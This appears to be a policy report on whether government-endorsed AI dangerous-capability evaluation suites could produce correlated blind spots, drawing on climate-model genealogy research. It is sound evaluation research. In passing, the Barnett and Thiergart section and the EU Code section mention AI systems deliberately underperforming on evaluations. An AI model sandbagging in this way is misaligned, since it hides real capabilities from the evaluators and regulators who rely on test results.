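# Official AI evaluation suites and the risk of a testing monoculture

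## What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures and what counts as a monoculture

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model (the trained system behind a chatbot or software agent) can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a biological or cyber attack. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside firms run them too. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Most large developers have published policies that tie these decisions to danger thresholds, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require such policies (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

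Many evaluators use an evaluation suite, a fixed collection of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. A suite becomes official when a public authority requires it, recommends it, accepts it as proof of compliance or uses it as its own reference. Official suites could make results comparable, which most currently are not. They could also lead separate evaluators to overlook the same dangers and mistake their agreement for proof. Climate scientists have studied a similar problem for years because they rely on dozens of models whose builders borrowed from one another. Little research has studied the problem directly in AI, so parts of the argument rest on that comparison.

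### From a threat to a decision in seven steps

Suppose a developer asks two competent teams, working independently, whether its new AI model would help someone produce a dangerous virus. Real evaluators have differed at every step of such an evaluation.

Each team begins with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is and what that person could do without AI. One team might choose a lone novice copying a known virus, another a trained group altering one. Anterola and colleagues compare the biology thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three developers describe roughly the same lower danger, help for people of modest skill or means, but Google DeepMind publishes no counterpart to the other two companies' thresholds for help to experts. Studies also define "novice" differently. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language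 Models*, a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) required biology participants to have passed at least one college-level life sciences course without having finished a degree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited people from English and philosophy, among other fields.

Testing teams can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need stand-in tasks. Written questions about laboratory problems are quick to run. Laboratory work takes weeks, but it also tests whether people can use the advice they get. Two studies from February 2026 show how widely the results can differ. Zhang and colleagues gave novices computer-based biology problems and found those with AI models 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025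 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within chance. Both studies used several of the same AI models. The designs differ in more than their tasks, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly. Still, a minister who saw only one of these results would form a very different impression depending on which one it was.

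The evaluation framework is the software that runs the tasks, gives the AI model its tools, and records and scores what it does. One team may use a ready-made framework. For example, when Zhang and colleagues tested AI models without human users, they ran the fixed-answer questions in Inspect and scored them with its built-in multiple-choice scorer. Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The other team may write its own software, and then has to decide details such as what to record when the AI model refuses to answer. In one virology test, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero, so the score did not distinguish refusal from inability. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that output also changes with the route of access (the ordinary product or the interface for programmers) and with whether web search is available.

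Elicitation is the effort to get an AI model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. One team may ask each question once, while another spends weeks on prompts and tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes chemical and biological tests in which AI models came close to the threshold with little elicitation, and concludes that stronger elicitation might have pushed them past it. When people use the models, results also depend on how well they use them. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants with AI models never uploaded an image for analysis, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often beat the novices who were using them.

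*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, ranks fully automatic scoring first, scoring by another AI model second, and scoring by human experts last, because automatic scoring lets a team run many more tests. The choice of what to score can matter as much as who scores it. Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI models across all participants when they counted completed tasks, but the group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps along the way. They also cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because of limits on the genetic material the trial supplied, and did so before they knew who belonged to which group.

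A score has no consequences until the team sets a threshold. Gupta and colleagues applied more than one threshold to the same study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. One was whether the AI model gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, and they found examples in all four fields. Another was whether people with the AI model wrote materially better plans than people with only public tools, and only the radiological plans met it. A team using only the first threshold would therefore have reported danger in the chemical, biological and nuclear fields, while a team using only the second would not.

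The last step is the decision, and similar evidence can lead to different decisions. Anterola and colleagues describe a case from April 2026 in which AI models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI put the model in its "High" risk class and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but that triggered nothing under Anthropic's formal scaling policy, which had no cyber threshold.

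If evaluating an AI model takes seven steps, with two reasonable options at each, there are 128 possible evaluations, and outsiders often cannot tell which one they are reading about. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a reporting checklist to address this problem. One of its examples is ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols, which OpenAI made open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but readers can follow it only if OpenAI documents it well.

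### Why a failed task proves little

Completing a task shows that an AI model has the ability, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks it or that the team tried too little or set the wrong task. Barnett and Thiergart write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that an evaluation can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not an upper bound. Their clearest example, now old, is a software security test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of flaw. When another project gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

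Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists the assumptions that must hold before a model's failure on a dangerous-capability evaluation can be reassuring. The evaluators must have considered every relevant threat, any model capable of the real harm must also be able to do their stand-in tasks, and their elicitation must have been adequate. With enough work, developers might justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since evaluators then need only outdo the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify them at present for AI systems that act on their own, partly because such a system might underperform on purpose.

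A negative result can still put a rough upper limit on how much a model helps. So few people finished the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. But a later analysis of all the tasks together put the likely ceiling on the benefit at about 2.6-fold for a typical task. That limit applies to novices using the AI models of mid-2025 after four hours of training in how to use them.

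Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its data support. Reflection, an AI developer, gave participants five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with an AI model. The report acknowledges that the study had a small sample, a large outlier, no laboratory work and no statistically significant result. It still concludes that neither AI model in the study offers novices material help, although a small study that finds no difference cannot show that none exists.

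Success at a task also has limits as evidence, because doing the task may be some way from causing the harm, as the contrast between computer-based and laboratory results suggests. A developer could also train an AI model on the test questions, a form of gaming that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) describes. But a false alarm at least draws attention and further checks, whereas two teams that miss the same danger produce reassuring reports that appear to confirm each other.

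### Climate models as an ensemble of opportunity

Climate scientists have had to work out how much weight to give agreement of this kind. A climate model is a computer program that simulates the physics, chemistry and biology of the atmosphere, land and oceans on a grid. The grid cells have shrunk over the decades to about a quarter of a degree, according to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025). Research centres have to approximate whatever is too small for the grid or too poorly understood, and they do so in different ways. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks all of them to run the same experiments with the same inputs, and collects the output so that anyone can compare it. In *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) expect more than 30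 centres to contribute to the current round, which will inform the next reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

In climate science, an ensemble is a set of models run on the same experiments and analysed together. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) explains that nobody designed the ensemble in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which contains models from whichever institutions have the resources and interest to take part. The paper traces the term "ensemble of opportunity" to Tebaldi and Knutti's *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), an ensemble's average should be more accurate than its individual members, but only to the extent that their errors are independent. Often they are not, because modelling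 centres share ideas, data and code, and some models are near-duplicates of others. AI evaluators seem to be a similar collection of whoever has the money, staff and access to run tests, though this comparison is an inference.

### Shared errors and two kinds of independence

Kleinberg and Raghavan formally defined "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). A scoring rule may look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because the organisations then all fail on the same cases. Evaluators form a monoculture when nominally separate organisations share so much that they tend to make the same errors. A shared blind spot is a danger that several of them miss for the same reason.

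Similarity alone does not make evaluations a monoculture. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that climate models should agree where observations give a clear answer, and that independence is useful only where they do not. Likewise, it is not a problem if two evaluators run identical software and both correctly find that an AI model can write working attack code. But evaluators who run different software still share a blind spot if they all miss a danger because they tested only written answers.

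*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty in comparing AI models. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the paper looks at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one large set of four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer in about 60% of these cases, compared with the third expected by chance. These figures are for AI models and do not carry over to the organisations that test them.

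Shared errors have to be compared with a baseline, because some dangers are hard for anyone to detect and two unrelated evaluators would both miss them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data of the kind that Kim and colleagues used. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement disappeared. But this correction can also mislead. When the analysis included only OpenAI's AI models, it attributed their common failures to hard questions, and the correlation emerged only when AI models from other companies were added. Anyone claiming a monoculture therefore has to state how much shared error they would expect from independent evaluators, which will be hard to estimate if all the available evaluators are alike.

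Evaluators are methodologically independent when they use different tasks, software, elicitation and scoring, and institutionally independent when they are free of pressure from the developer or authority whose interests the result affects. The Ada Lovelace Institute was worried mainly about such pressure in 2024, when it found that companies could choose their own evaluations and that outsiders without existing ties to a company had limited access. But a government laboratory free of company pressure will still repeat a company's mistakes if it runs the same suite in the same way.

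Real studies mix the two. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and blind assessment of the samples limited the effect any pressure could have had. Amazon and Reflection are separate companies, but staff of Nemesys Insights co-wrote the framework by Gupta and colleagues and helped develop the scoring criteria for Reflection's influenza study. This is evidence of some shared expertise, but showing a shared error would require finding a danger that both studies missed.

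### Four questions about official suites

Whether official suites create a harmful monoculture depends on four questions, each needing different evidence. The first is whether evaluators share methods, which their reports and code can show where these are public. The second is whether sharing methods makes their errors correlated. Testing this requires knowing the correct result independently, for instance by giving several evaluators an AI model with a known dangerous ability and seeing which of them find it. Results from climate models and from AI models' wrong answers make such a correlation plausible but don't establish it.

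It is unclear whether official endorsement leads more evaluators to share the same tools. They might have converged anyway, because a good free tool attracts users whether or not a government endorses it. In that case, withdrawing the endorsement would not make testing more varied. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* shows one way endorsement could matter. If American draft guidelines for automated tests rely on the API and focus narrowly on accuracy, other differences in how AI models behave will go unmeasured.

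The final question is whether the harm exceeds the gain from common tests, which is substantial. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, because a company can now adopt a weaker threshold than its competitors while claiming to meet similar commitments. They would leave every company free to be stricter. Such a minimum reduces the variety of tests only slightly if evaluators keep running other tests, but considerably if they run nothing else.

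## How governments make an evaluation official

A government can make an evaluation official in at least six ways. In rough order of legal force, it can require a named test by law, accept a test as proof of compliance, publish guidance, test AI models itself, license the evaluators, or give away testing software. Legal force is a poor guide to influence, though, since the American test that seems to matter most in 2026 is formally voluntary.

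The routes also differ in how many of an evaluation's seven steps they fix (threat scenario, tasks, software, elicitation, scoring, threshold and decision), from only one to nearly all. A law that fixed the tasks and the scoring would make evaluations far more alike than a law that fixed only who may run them.

### No developer has to run a named test

A law that named an evaluation suite would set the tasks and scoring, and probably the software too, since a suite comes with rules for running it. The law could also set a threshold. Evaluators would keep some freedom over elicitation and could still add their own tests.

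No authority appears to have passed such a law for dangerous capabilities. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, comes closest. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to set up and keep running a classified set of tests that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models cross the threshold. But the order binds agencies, not developers, and under section 3(c) it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release.

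A 2025 bill in Congress from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up an AI evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer above a set level of computing power would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Making the programme compulsory would not commit it to a named suite, because the officials who run it could change the tests from one AI model to the next.

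The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a programme built much like an official suite, but for other purposes. Its AI Technology Evaluation gives every participating developer the same unseen data, metrics and scoring (Defense One, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A similar evaluation of cyber or biological attack capabilities would set the same tasks and scoring for every participant.

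Some of the pressure for official standards comes from developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called in December 2026 for standards to keep people in control of AI. Such a standard could name a specific test, or it could describe the quality of the evaluation work and leave the choice of test open, as the European Union has done.

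### The European Union sets a standard of work, not a list of tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to, for example, public health or security. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Developers who sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. Developers can also demonstrate compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to an AI model or ordering its recall, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

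The Code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyber attacks; and large-scale manipulation. Signatories write their own scenarios for each. When they look for further dangers, they must take account of relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its scientific panel and any other initiative the Office endorses for the purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. Public bodies can therefore influence what developers look for without prescribing a test.

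Signatories can choose which tasks to use. The examples include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much an AI model helps people, but no specific benchmark is named. Signatories must also include open-ended testing to find behaviour they did not expect. This is relevant to the risk of a monoculture because it requires developers to look beyond any fixed set of tasks, however widely used.

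Appendix 3 is strictest about elicitation. Signatories must minimise the chance that they did too little to draw out the AI model's abilities or that it underperformed on purpose, for instance by changing the model's tools and computing budget or training it further. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in their own scenario. Barnett and Thiergart set a similar condition for trusting a negative result about misuse. The appendix also covers resources, and gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations.

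The Code's scoring requirements are mainly about disclosure. Signatories must report to the AI Office how they scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. They set their own thresholds, which must be measurable and include at least one level the model has not reached. They may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable by those criteria, with a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.

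The Code's recurring standard is "at least state-of-the-art". This wording lets the EU avoid writing a particular test into its rules that AI models may soon outgrow. It might also lead cautious developers to pick whichever method their competitors already use, since that is the easiest to defend as state of the art, but this is a guess about incentives that nobody has yet measured. A widely recognised international standard could have a stronger effect, because signatories may be able to rely on one where it covers the Code's requirements. If such a standard named a suite, the suite could become accepted proof of compliance without any change to the AI Act.

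### Outside evaluators and the "similarly safe" exemption

The Code normally requires outside evaluators as well as the developer's own team. The outside evaluators need expertise in the danger and in testing, secure systems, and an agreement to protect confidential information. They do not need to use different tasks or software from the developer, so a qualified firm could rerun the developer's suite in the developer's software. Even if that firm were institutionally independent, its evaluation would have almost no methodological independence.

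A developer may go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The Code doesn't prescribe methods for this testing, so this testing may add more variety than the evaluation before release. But it happens when the public is already using the model.

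Neither requirement applies if an AI model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three AI models of different sizes together: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one, it does not have to repeat all the work for the smaller one.

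The exemption has three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new AI model could cause the harm. It must not know of any difference in abilities, design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" that the developer chooses. A reference model must normally have passed the full assessment, but one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify if there is no good reason to think it unsafe.

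Suppose the benchmarks consist of written questions, and the new AI model has improved mainly at operating laboratory software. Its scores could match those of the reference model, and the developer would have no duty to bring in outsiders who might notice the improvement. A developer that knew about the improvement could not use the exemption, so the weakness is limited to dangers the developer has overlooked. However, outside evaluators are most useful for finding those dangers.

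### Guidance on how to run a benchmark

American guidance is narrower. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, drafted NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models, and took public comments until 31 March 2026. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

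Guidance of this kind mostly covers the steps from running the tasks to reporting the scores. Developers still choose which danger to test for and decide what to do about the result. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents Princeton University researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks with tools.

The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has limited its advice in a similar way. Its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover building an evaluation, interpreting the results or testing safeguards adversarially, and it mostly leaves out evaluations of agents. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and to a protocol from METR, an independent evaluator, so evaluators in several countries may end up with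 the same advice.

Voluntary guidance can later acquire legal force. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, each framework would have to incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods. An auditor would have to decide which methods are widely accepted, and published government guidance would be an obvious place to look.

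### Governments that run the tests themselves

CAISI also tests AI models before release, by agreement with their developers. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI began participating in 2024 and that many other leading developers have since joined. The early agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A government that tests an AI model itself controls its whole evaluation, from the scenario to the scoring, but developers remain free to test differently.

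Executive Order 14409 goes further by attaching a consequence to the score. An AI model that crosses the NSA's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then, under a voluntary framework, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not set the threshold or the tasks. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which AI models it covers.

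Sources disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary "in name only". The Congressional Research Service treats the order as voluntary and warns that developers could decline to take part. But it also notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to an AI model with advanced cyber capabilities. After that, developers may not feel free to refuse a test.

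Secrecy has mixed effects on the risk of monoculture. A classified test may remain different from the tests developers use, because developers cannot copy tasks they have never seen or train an AI model to pass them. But outsiders also cannot check it for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside party able to catch errors. It proposes adding independent assessors.

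Making a government test compulsory would not by itself give it much force. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before every release. CAISI could not block a model under this framework, and a developer could release the model if the evaluation missed its deadline. CAISI's staffing and tools would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be. A short deadline could also push an overstretched agency towards ready-made tests, though this is an inference.

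Britain's AI Security Institute also tests AI models, and the members of the international network hold joint testing exercises. These exercises place no obligations on developers. They could make the institutes' methods more alike, but they also make it possible to compare how different teams test the same model, which separate reports rarely do.

### Licensing the evaluators

A government can also leave the testing to others and control who does it. The American debate involves licensing evaluators as well as licensing AI models. A June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISI license "independent verification organizations". According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these organizations would audit whether large developers follow the law and assess whether their safety frameworks reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable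 level.

A licence of this kind determines who judges the developer's thresholds and decisions. Its conditions could leave the tasks, software, elicitation and scoring to each firm, in which case licensed firms could in principle all test differently. But if CAISI licensed only firms that used a recognised suite, the licence would work much like a legal requirement to use that suite.

By early December 2026, three bills on advanced AI were under serious discussion in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous AI models. They differ over who would do the testing, as Hashim and colleagues describe.

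| Bill | Who would test | Main power over AI models | Form in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards, with power to block release | House discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Senate bill from Adam Schiff |
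| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | House bill from Lori Trahan |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would concentrate the most testing in one organisation. Government evaluators would examine AI models both before companies used them internally and before release, so a mistake in the government's method could affect every company at once. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The other two bills would spread the work across several organisations, which would allow different methods but not guarantee them.

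None of these bills is law. The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Its Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised version. By mid-September, eleven other or related AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published separate principles in October that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

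Companies are meanwhile hiring auditors, though no system exists to license them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with a White House task force to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The six companies could each hire a different firm with its own methods, or they could all hire the same one.

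### Free public software

Free software has the least legal force of the six routes. Anyone who adopts Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, has chosen their testing software and often part of their scoring method. Users still choose the danger to test for, the tasks, the elicitation method and the threshold, and they can replace the built-in scorers.

Shared software can make evaluators alike in a way that written guidance cannot, because teams that run the same code can inherit the same bug. Teams that follow the same advice still write their own code and will probably make different mistakes in it.

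## How shared code makes climate models alike

Climate scientists have been measuring the effects of shared software since at least 2011. They know roughly which groups use whose code, so they can check whether climate models that share code produce similar results. They usually do, but the exceptions matter as much because they show that a common origin alone proves little about how similar two models' results will be.

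### How code travels between groups

Few modelling centres write a climate model from scratch. The quickest alternative is to copy an existing one, change part of it and give it a new name, which programmers call forking. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022), the draft of a paper published the following year, describes forking as very common and warns that outsiders may assume that a model with a new name is independent. For example, China's FIO-ESM kept the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea-ice code of the American CCSM4 and added a treatment of surface waves.

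A centre can also borrow just one part of a model. A climate model combines separate programs for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice, and a centre can replace one of them and keep the rest. Australia's ACCESS-CM2 and South Korea's KACE-1-0-G both use an atmosphere program from Britain's Met Office, according to *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023).

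Groups can share ideas without exchanging code. Each climate model approximates the effect of clouds with a simplified formula called a scheme. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, explains in a summary of the published paper that one group may write its own program from another group's published results. The second group then inherits any mistaken assumption about clouds, though not typing errors in the original program.

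### Code spreads when others can get it

Kuma and colleagues traced the ancestry of 167 climate models using published descriptions, project records and the modelling centres' websites. Of these, 114 were in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6, the three rounds before the current one. A family is all the models that descend from the same oldest ancestor. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) reports that their published paper identifies 12 main families.

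Kuma, Bender and Jönsson's *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity'* (2022), which accompanied the draft, lists 14 model families, some of them tiny. It also gives the number of entries from each family in each round. An entry is one configuration or resolution of a climate model, and repeat runs of the same configuration do not count as separate entries.

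| Family | Who could use the code | CMIP3 | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCM (United States) | Anyone, because the source code is public | 3 | 17 | 32 |
| ECMWF (Europe) | Many European centres, under licence | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| HadAM (Britain) | Members of an international consortium | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| IPSL (France) | Mainly its own centre | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| INM (Russia) | Mainly its own centre | 1 | 1 | 3 |
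| CanAM (Canada) | Mainly its own centre | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| CSIRO (Australia) | Mainly its own centre | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The three families with shared code grew from 10 entries to 71, while the four with private code grew from 6 to 9. The three largest families in each round supplied half of all entries in CMIP3 and about 70% in CMIP6.

Kuma and colleagues conclude that access to code helped determine how large each family of climate models became. If all code were open, they suggest, groups might instead choose whichever code gave the best results. The counts fit their explanation but can't separate the effect of access from that of quality, since a widely shared climate model may also be a good one.

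A model family can grow even if outsiders don't adopt its code. In CMIP6, the Met Office and its partners supplied 9 of the 12 entries in the HadAM family, so most of that family's growth came from one centre submitting more versions of its own work. In the CCM family, by contrast, institutions other than the American centre behind the original code supplied 24 of the 32 entries.

The size of a family also depends on how far back its ancestry is traced. CCM and ECMWF share an ancestor, but Kuma and colleagues treat them as two families because they separated in the 1980s and have since become large and diverse. As a single family, they would account for 59 of the 103 entries in CMIP6.

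### Tracing kinship through development history

In *Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections* (2018), Boé tested whether sharing code makes climate models' results more alike by counting how many of the four main components (atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice) each pair of models had in common. The more components a pair shared, the closer its results were, for average climate and for future change. Even one shared component generally made the results noticeably more alike, globally and regionally. Boé could not establish that any component mattered more than the others.

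Abramowitz and colleagues explain that, for the test, Boé treated two components as identical if they had the same main version number, so versions 4 and 4.5 of a land component called CLM counted as the same. But centres do not number their versions consistently. A new whole number may mark a complete rewrite at one centre and a modest update at another.

The same method later gave a weaker result for West African rainfall. *Model uncertainty in future changes in West African precipitation*, by Monerie, Arama and Boé, compared the summer rainfall that 39 CMIP6 climate models project for the region. Projections were more alike when two models shared at least three components, and sharing an atmosphere or land component had a strong effect. The evidence is limited, because one comparison had only 11 related pairs against 567 pairs with no shared components, and the pattern varied between monsoon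 regions. Whether a single shared component matters therefore seems to depend on what scientists use the models to predict.

Development history is an incomplete guide to how closely climate models are related, and better records would only partly fix that. Few centres publish their source code, so Kuma and colleagues could not measure how much of its parent's code each model had kept. They acknowledge that some members of a family may be almost independent of the rest. They also based their family tree on the atmosphere component of each model, because clouds are the main reason climate models disagree about future warming. Two models with the same ocean component but different atmosphere components would therefore look unrelated.

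Shared code can also behave differently at different centres. Each component contains adjustable settings, and a centre tunes them until the component works well with the others. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium says this is why some related models produce quite different results. Differences in elicitation might have a similar effect in AI evaluation.

Even basic facts about which models share code can be in dispute. Monerie and colleagues list the Australian climate model ACCESS-ESM1-5 as having the same atmosphere as ACCESS-CM2. Merrifield and colleagues say its atmosphere comes from the previous generation. The model's output supports them, because it is closer to the output of unrelated climate models than to that of its presumed family.

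### Tracing kinship through output

Scientists can also look for similarities in the models' results without examining the code. Masson and Knutti did this in 2011, and Knutti and colleagues did it again for CMIP5 in 2013. Both studies compared patterns of temperature and rainfall from control simulations, in which nothing outside the climate system changes. They used hierarchical clustering, which groups the most similar models first and then joins those groups into larger ones to form a tree. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, the trees closely matched what was known about shared components. The trees did not show how to correct for the similarities.

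Merrifield and colleagues then developed a rule for deciding which climate models belong together. They started with maps of average surface temperature and sea-level pressure for 1905 to 2005. Runs of the same model differ by chance from decade to decade, but averaging over a century removes most of these differences. They then left out regions where all the models looked alike and regions where runs of a single model still varied a lot.

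For each pair of runs, they calculate the typical difference between the two temperature maps and between the two pressure maps (the root-mean-square difference, adjusted for the area of each grid cell). They divide each figure by its average over the ensemble, so that temperature and pressure count equally:

distance = ½ × (temperature difference ÷ average temperature difference + pressure difference ÷ average pressure difference)

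A distance of 1 therefore means two runs are about as different as an average pair. Repeat runs of the same climate model are usually about 0.05 apart. For distances between roughly 0.1 and 0.6, the researchers had to use their judgement. They set two conditions for a family: its members must all be closer to one another than to any outsider, and each member's median distance to the rest of the family must be below 0.56.

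They chose a threshold of 0.56, which they call subjective, to keep the closely spaced models at the centre of CMIP6 from merging into one very large family. They checked the resulting families against published descriptions of the climate models. For example, all five CMIP6 climate models with the Met Office's newer atmosphere ended up in the same family.

The rule reduces the 37 named climate models in the CMIP6 data to 19 groups, some of which contain only one model. The 29 in CMIP5 form 20 groups. CMIP6 has almost three times as many runs as CMIP5, 218 against 75, but no more distinct groups. An ensemble can therefore grow without increasing its effective number, which is the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information.

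Abramowitz and colleagues point out that comparing output can wrongly class two climate models as dependent when they reach similar results through different mechanisms. Merrifield and colleagues' rule groups models from two French centres, CNRM and IPSL, into one family, although no shared atmosphere component explains the grouping. The cause could be closer collaboration between the centres or their similar ocean components, but the output does not show which.

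Related models can also be mistaken for unrelated ones. The American climate model E3SM-1-1 belongs to the CCM family by ancestry, but its output is so distinctive that Merrifield and colleagues class it as having no family. Two Japanese climate models, MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L, share an atmospheric component but differ more than most unrelated pairs do. Kuma and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Remmers and colleagues assembled simulations of water flow from interchangeable parts. The team therefore knew the true family tree, but could not fully recover it from the output.

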